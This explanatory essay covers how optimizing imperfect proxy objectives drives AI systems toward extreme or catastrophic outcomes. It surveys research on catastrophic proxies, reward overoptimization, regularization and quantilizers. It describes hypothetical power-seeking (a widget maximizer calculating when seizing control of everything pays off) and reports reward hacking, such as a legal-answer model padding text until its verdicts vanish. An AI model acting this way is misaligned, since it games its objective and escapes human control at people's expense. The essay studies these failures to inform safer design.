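In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that increase with all the same attributes as human value but trade them off differently. Maximizing such a proxy leads to the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, for bounded regions, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

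How much this matters depends on the frontier. In the workshop, the frontier is the side from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and 3x + 2y is at least 9 everywhere on it, so the owner loses at most 2 of the possible 11 with any proxy of this kind. In the content example, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10. A badly weighted proxy that counts all four attributes can therefore lead to a worse result than one that omits two of them and weights the others correctly.

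Cross and colleagues also study a world with a finite number of states, where people and the trained system each rate every state from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the ratings differ on at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if enough optimization of it always brings human value to its lowest possible level. If people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β allows at least one error. In the proof, the researchers copy the human ratings and change the worst state's rating to 1.

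Their illustration is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight or turn.

| Outcome | Human rating | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three outcomes out of four, but an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 outcomes, and a proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still have this flaw. If people do rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors, because it must also lower its rating of every perfect state. (This version of the theorem assumes at least three different human ratings.)

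The theorem makes precise the worry that Barnett's evidence does not rule out a few overrated outcomes. The danger comes from searching for the highest rating, which finds an error wherever it is. The worst outcome here is not at an edge, because a list of four outcomes has no geometry.

But proving that a catastrophic proxy exists does not show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues chose the location and size of the error to do the most harm. If the error instead fell on one of the four outcomes at random, with a random rating between 0 and 1, the crash would get the highest rating one time in 40. Training errors are not random in this way either. They may cluster in unfamiliar situations, which would make the risk greater, or they may be small where the stakes are obvious, since a model that has read about train crashes is unlikely to rate one as perfect.

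Cross and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In a version of their model with continuous states, they construct the catastrophic proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst state, and they describe the result as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the training guarantee is strict enough. Estimating the actual risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. They suggest that training tends to produce simple functions, but say that this assumption alone is too vague to yield a probability. They still recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better options rather than always choosing the best one.

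### Goals with a target value

Another way to avoid extremes is to ask for a specific amount. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines a system that makes widgets. If its objective is to make as many as possible, taking over the world would help it make more. If its objective is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, it should make 15 and stop. This objective is concave and has an interior optimum, like −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² in the workshop.

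Armstrong points out that chance complicates this. If v is uncertain, the system maximizes the average score, which is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

E means the average, and var(v) is the variance, the average squared distance of v from its own mean. The identity follows from splitting v − 15 into v − E[v] and E[v] − 15, squaring, and taking the average, which makes the cross term zero. The system can remove the second loss by making v average 15, but it can remove the first only by eliminating randomness in v. The designer may never have thought about the variance, but minimizing the total loss drives it to its minimum of zero. A solution that is interior in the number of widgets is therefore on the boundary once the variance is included as a variable.

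The size of this incentive depends on how much uncertainty is left. In the table below, each plan makes 15 widgets on average and has two equally likely results.

| Plan | Possible output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 13 or 17 | −4 |
| Add a backup supplier | 14 or 16 | −1 |
| Control the whole supply chain | 14.9 or 15.1 | −0.01 |
| Control anything that could interfere | 14.99 or 15.01 | −0.0001 |

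The backup supplier gains 3 points and control of the supply chain gains another 0.99, but the last step gains less than 0.01. Once the average is on target, further control can gain at most the remaining variance, so any larger penalty in the objective for further control stops the system. If the objective subtracts 1 point for each step, the system adds the backup supplier and stops. If it subtracts 0.05, the system also takes over the supply chain but skips the last step. With no penalty, the system takes every available step, like the helpers that guard Yudkowsky's cauldron. The objective penalizes harm to other people only if the designer has included that harm.

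The objective already penalizes failure. Suppose a system with a backup supplier could try to seize control of everything, with a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting down the factory. Making no widgets scores −225, so that risk lowers the expected score by 2.25 points, while perfect control would raise it by only 1. The attempt raises the expected score only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 1 in 225, so the objective favors seizing control when the system is almost certain to succeed.

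## Experiments on trained systems

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and the goal is the highest expected total reward, finding the best policy is a linear program, so the vertex theorem applies exactly.

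### Policies as corners

A simple thermostat faces two situations, cold and warm, and has two actions, heater on and heater off. Its policy determines how often each of the four combinations of situation and action occurs. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that combination, so it is linear in the frequencies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses frequencies that give less weight to later steps. The achievable frequencies form a flat-sided region whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation.

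The thermostat has four deterministic policies: always heat, never heat, heat only when warm, and heat only when cold. All four are corners, and ordinary thermostats follow the last one. A corner in this space means consistent behavior, which need not be extreme. A thermostat that tossed a coin to decide whether to heat a cold room would be far from any corner, and its behavior would be much stranger than an ordinary thermostat's.

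### How training can overshoot

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain why training on a proxy reward can first help and then hurt. The workshop's five-sided region can represent the region of policies. Suppose the true reward is 2x + 3y, the proxy is 3x + 2y, and training starts at (1, 1). Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches the sloping side at (2.2, 1.8), then along that side to the proxy's best corner.

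| Stage | Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Training meets the boundary | (2.2, 1.8) | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| End | (3, 1) | 11 | 9 |

Inside the region, both rewards increase with more of both products. Along the sloping side, more of one product means less of the other, and a move that raises one reward lowers the other. If the true reward also gave x the larger weight, it would keep rising all the way to the corner.

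To estimate how often true reward falls, the researchers generated small artificial worlds (grids, cliff walks, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states) and made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. They then increased the optimization pressure step by step. Across 30,400 data points, true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure counts falls of any size and depends on how the researchers drew the worlds and rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often true reward falls in real projects. They also computed the policies directly and trained no neural networks.

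Their remedy is to stop training early, when the proxy starts rising too slowly. In the workshop example, the proxy gains 3.6 per unit of distance toward the boundary but only 0.7 along the side, about 20% of the earlier rate. The rule stops training when this proportion drops below the sine of the largest angle that might separate the proxy and true rewards. Here the angle is about 23 degrees and the threshold is 38%, so training stops at the boundary, where the true reward is 9.8.

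In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward that could be the true one, within the allowed angle, would start to fall. If the proxy had been right, the workshop would still have stopped at 10.2 and missed the 11 at the corner. Designers also have to supply the angle, and if they underestimate it they lose the guarantee.

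### Holding the policy off the corner

Developers of language models often use regularization instead, usually by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a strength β multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy then follows a simple rule:

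new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β).

The penalty rises so steeply as an answer's probability nears zero that reducing it to zero is never worthwhile. Every answer that the reference policy might give therefore keeps some probability, and the optimum is no longer at a corner.

β determines how far this moves the optimum. The table shows two answers, each compared with alternatives that all earn the same reward. The common answer starts with a probability of 0.1 and earns a reward 1 higher than its alternatives, while the rare one starts at one in a million and earns a reward 2 higher.

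| β | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

At β = 0.1 both policies are still in the interior, but almost at a corner. If the rare answer is terrible but its reward is too high, the penalty protects well at β = 1 and hardly at all at β = 0.1, because the protection depends on the size of the reward error relative to β.

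*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case with three answers. Two start with a probability of 0.49 each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third starts at 0.02 and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Average acceptability starts at 0.743. Because reward and acceptability are positively correlated at the start, a little optimization raises the average. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the third answer's probability approaches 1 and the average falls toward 0.4.

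A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, limits optimization by ranking the options that a reference policy might produce and picking at random from the top fraction q. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however much the reward overrates it. With q = 1%, a bad answer that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Over 10,000 separate uses, that answer could still be expected about once. The cap also applies to rare options that are brilliant, and the guarantee is only as good as the reference policy.

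### Controllers that use only full force

A robot's motor can push with any force between full reverse and full forward, so the corners are these two extremes. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) investigates why learned controllers often switch between them, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

Their explanation starts with a linear program. Let a be the force, which ranges from −1 to 1, and let k be the value of a unit of forward force at a given moment. If force enters the equations of motion linearly, the best action maximizes k × a minus any penalty in the objective for using force.

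| Charge for force | Best a when k = 0.5 | Best a when k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Size of a | 0 | 1 |
| a² | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With no penalty on force, even a tiny benefit makes full force the best choice. A penalty proportional to force can also make it best to switch the motor off, but of the three cases, only a penalty proportional to the square of the force makes moderate force the best choice.

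Seyde and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. They took four learning algorithms that normally choose from the whole range of forces and made versions that could use only the two extremes. The restricted versions generally performed as well as the originals. The unrestricted controllers also mostly settled on extreme forces, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. The main exceptions fit the theory. For example, in one pole-balancing task that penalized force, the unrestricted controller swung the pole up with full force and then held it steady with almost none.

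This is good evidence that a trained system can reach the boundary, and that the mathematical explanation for why it does so is correct. The behavior is harmless in simulation but wears out real hardware. Most of the tasks do not penalize energy use or wear, so these are omitted variables.

Adding the missing penalty for force helped, but on tasks where reward was rare, unrestricted controllers learned to use little force and never found the reward. Controllers limited to extreme forces still solved these tasks because they could not reduce their force and so kept exploring.

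### Language models trained by reinforcement

Language models also drift toward deterministic policies. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it always picks the same one. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, by default without a KL penalty.

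Entropy fell toward zero in every experiment. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The researchers fitted the relation R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero.

These models became better at their tasks as they approached a corner, because their reward measured whether answers were correct. But they might settle on the wrong corner. In a linear program, every local optimum is also a global optimum. A model in training, however, learns only from the answers it produces, so it cannot learn that alternatives are better once it has nearly stopped trying them. Cui and colleagues got higher scores by restricting the updates that reduced entropy most. *Revisiting Entropy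 in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a more severe loss of entropy to worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

The outcome is very different when the reward leaves out correctness. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right or even present. They limited answers to 256 tokens (word fragments) and prompted the model to put its verdict on the last line.

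| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Answers with a verdict in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 50.0% | 7.2% |

By the end of training, the average length in the training logs was exactly 256 tokens. The proxy score would have kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but that many words did not fit within the token limit. Other content mostly crowded out the verdict, which the proxy left out. Training included a KL penalty, but β was only 0.02.

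Sahoo and Shenk could not determine whether the model had learned to avoid verdicts or reached the token limit before giving one. Testing it with a higher limit would settle this. Only some of the rewarded features reached an extreme. Citations had the largest weight in the proxy, yet the trained model produced fewer than one per answer. Length had the smallest weight but reached its limit, probably because writing more is easy.

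Chatbot developers more often learn their proxy from people's choices between pairs of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization such a proxy can support. In their model, the gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and its reference, σ is the spread in quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Further optimization cannot raise the limit once K exceeds the logarithm, and more data raises it very slowly. If every answer were relevant, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

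The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller models learned proxies from its choices. The predicted pattern fitted the results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not establish that quality falls with further optimization. However, an earlier study with a similar design, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), found that quality rose and then fell.

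*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a starker conclusion in theory. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities, however, can use an imperfect proxy to improve on the present state of affairs. The result is difficult to apply because it is hard to know where a real system falls between these two cases.

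### Extreme behavior without a reason

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks in which extremes score badly. Each model played each task ten times for 100 steps and saw its rewards after every step. When the task was to keep one quantity near a target, both models mostly succeeded. When there were two independent quantities, they sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini pushed a quantity with a target of 100 to more than 11,000.

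In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two goods, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. The best plan was to keep the totals even. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced but gave all ten units to the first good at every step shown from step 11 onward. By the last step, those ten units earned less than 1 point, while the penalty for imbalance was 460 points.

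The theorems cannot explain this, because the objective had its optimum in the middle and the model still went to a corner, which greatly lowered its score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses, including that the models may copy their own recent actions, so that a small imbalance becomes a repeated pattern, or that earlier training may have added up different goals linearly and taught the models to favor corner solutions. The experiment does not distinguish between these, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. The experiment does show that extreme behavior alone is not evidence of powerful optimization.

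### Whether trained networks seek reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected to treating trained networks as if they searched for the highest reward. He argued that reward changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations came before it, and that the finished network need not represent reward at all, let alone pursue it. If a robot never seizes its own reward button during training, nothing strengthens the tendency to seize it, even if that would earn the highest possible reward.

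The objection weakens any argument that goes straight from "this plan has the highest reward" to "the system will carry out this plan". But training can produce extremes even if the network does not seek reward. Sahoo and Shenk's model did not need to have long answers as a goal. Longer answers scored higher, so training strengthened whatever produced them until the answers reached the token limit.

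People can also reintroduce search when they use the finished model. A common method is to generate N answers and keep the one that a reward model rates highest. If one in a million of the model's answers is terrible but gets the top rating, choosing the best of 1,000 selects such an answer about 0.1% of the time, while choosing the best of a million from the same model does so 63% of the time.

Edge instantiation would be a systematic failure: the system would pursue the same wrong result each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in current models is bias, which repeats across attempts, and how much is variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They gave models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each.

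Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. In one family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as erratic as smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

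This finding concerns the share of error that comes from variance. If bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, that share rises from 20% to 50% even though the model has become more reliable in both respects. More importantly for edge instantiation, Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the objective. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the error it causes would come to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not that one.
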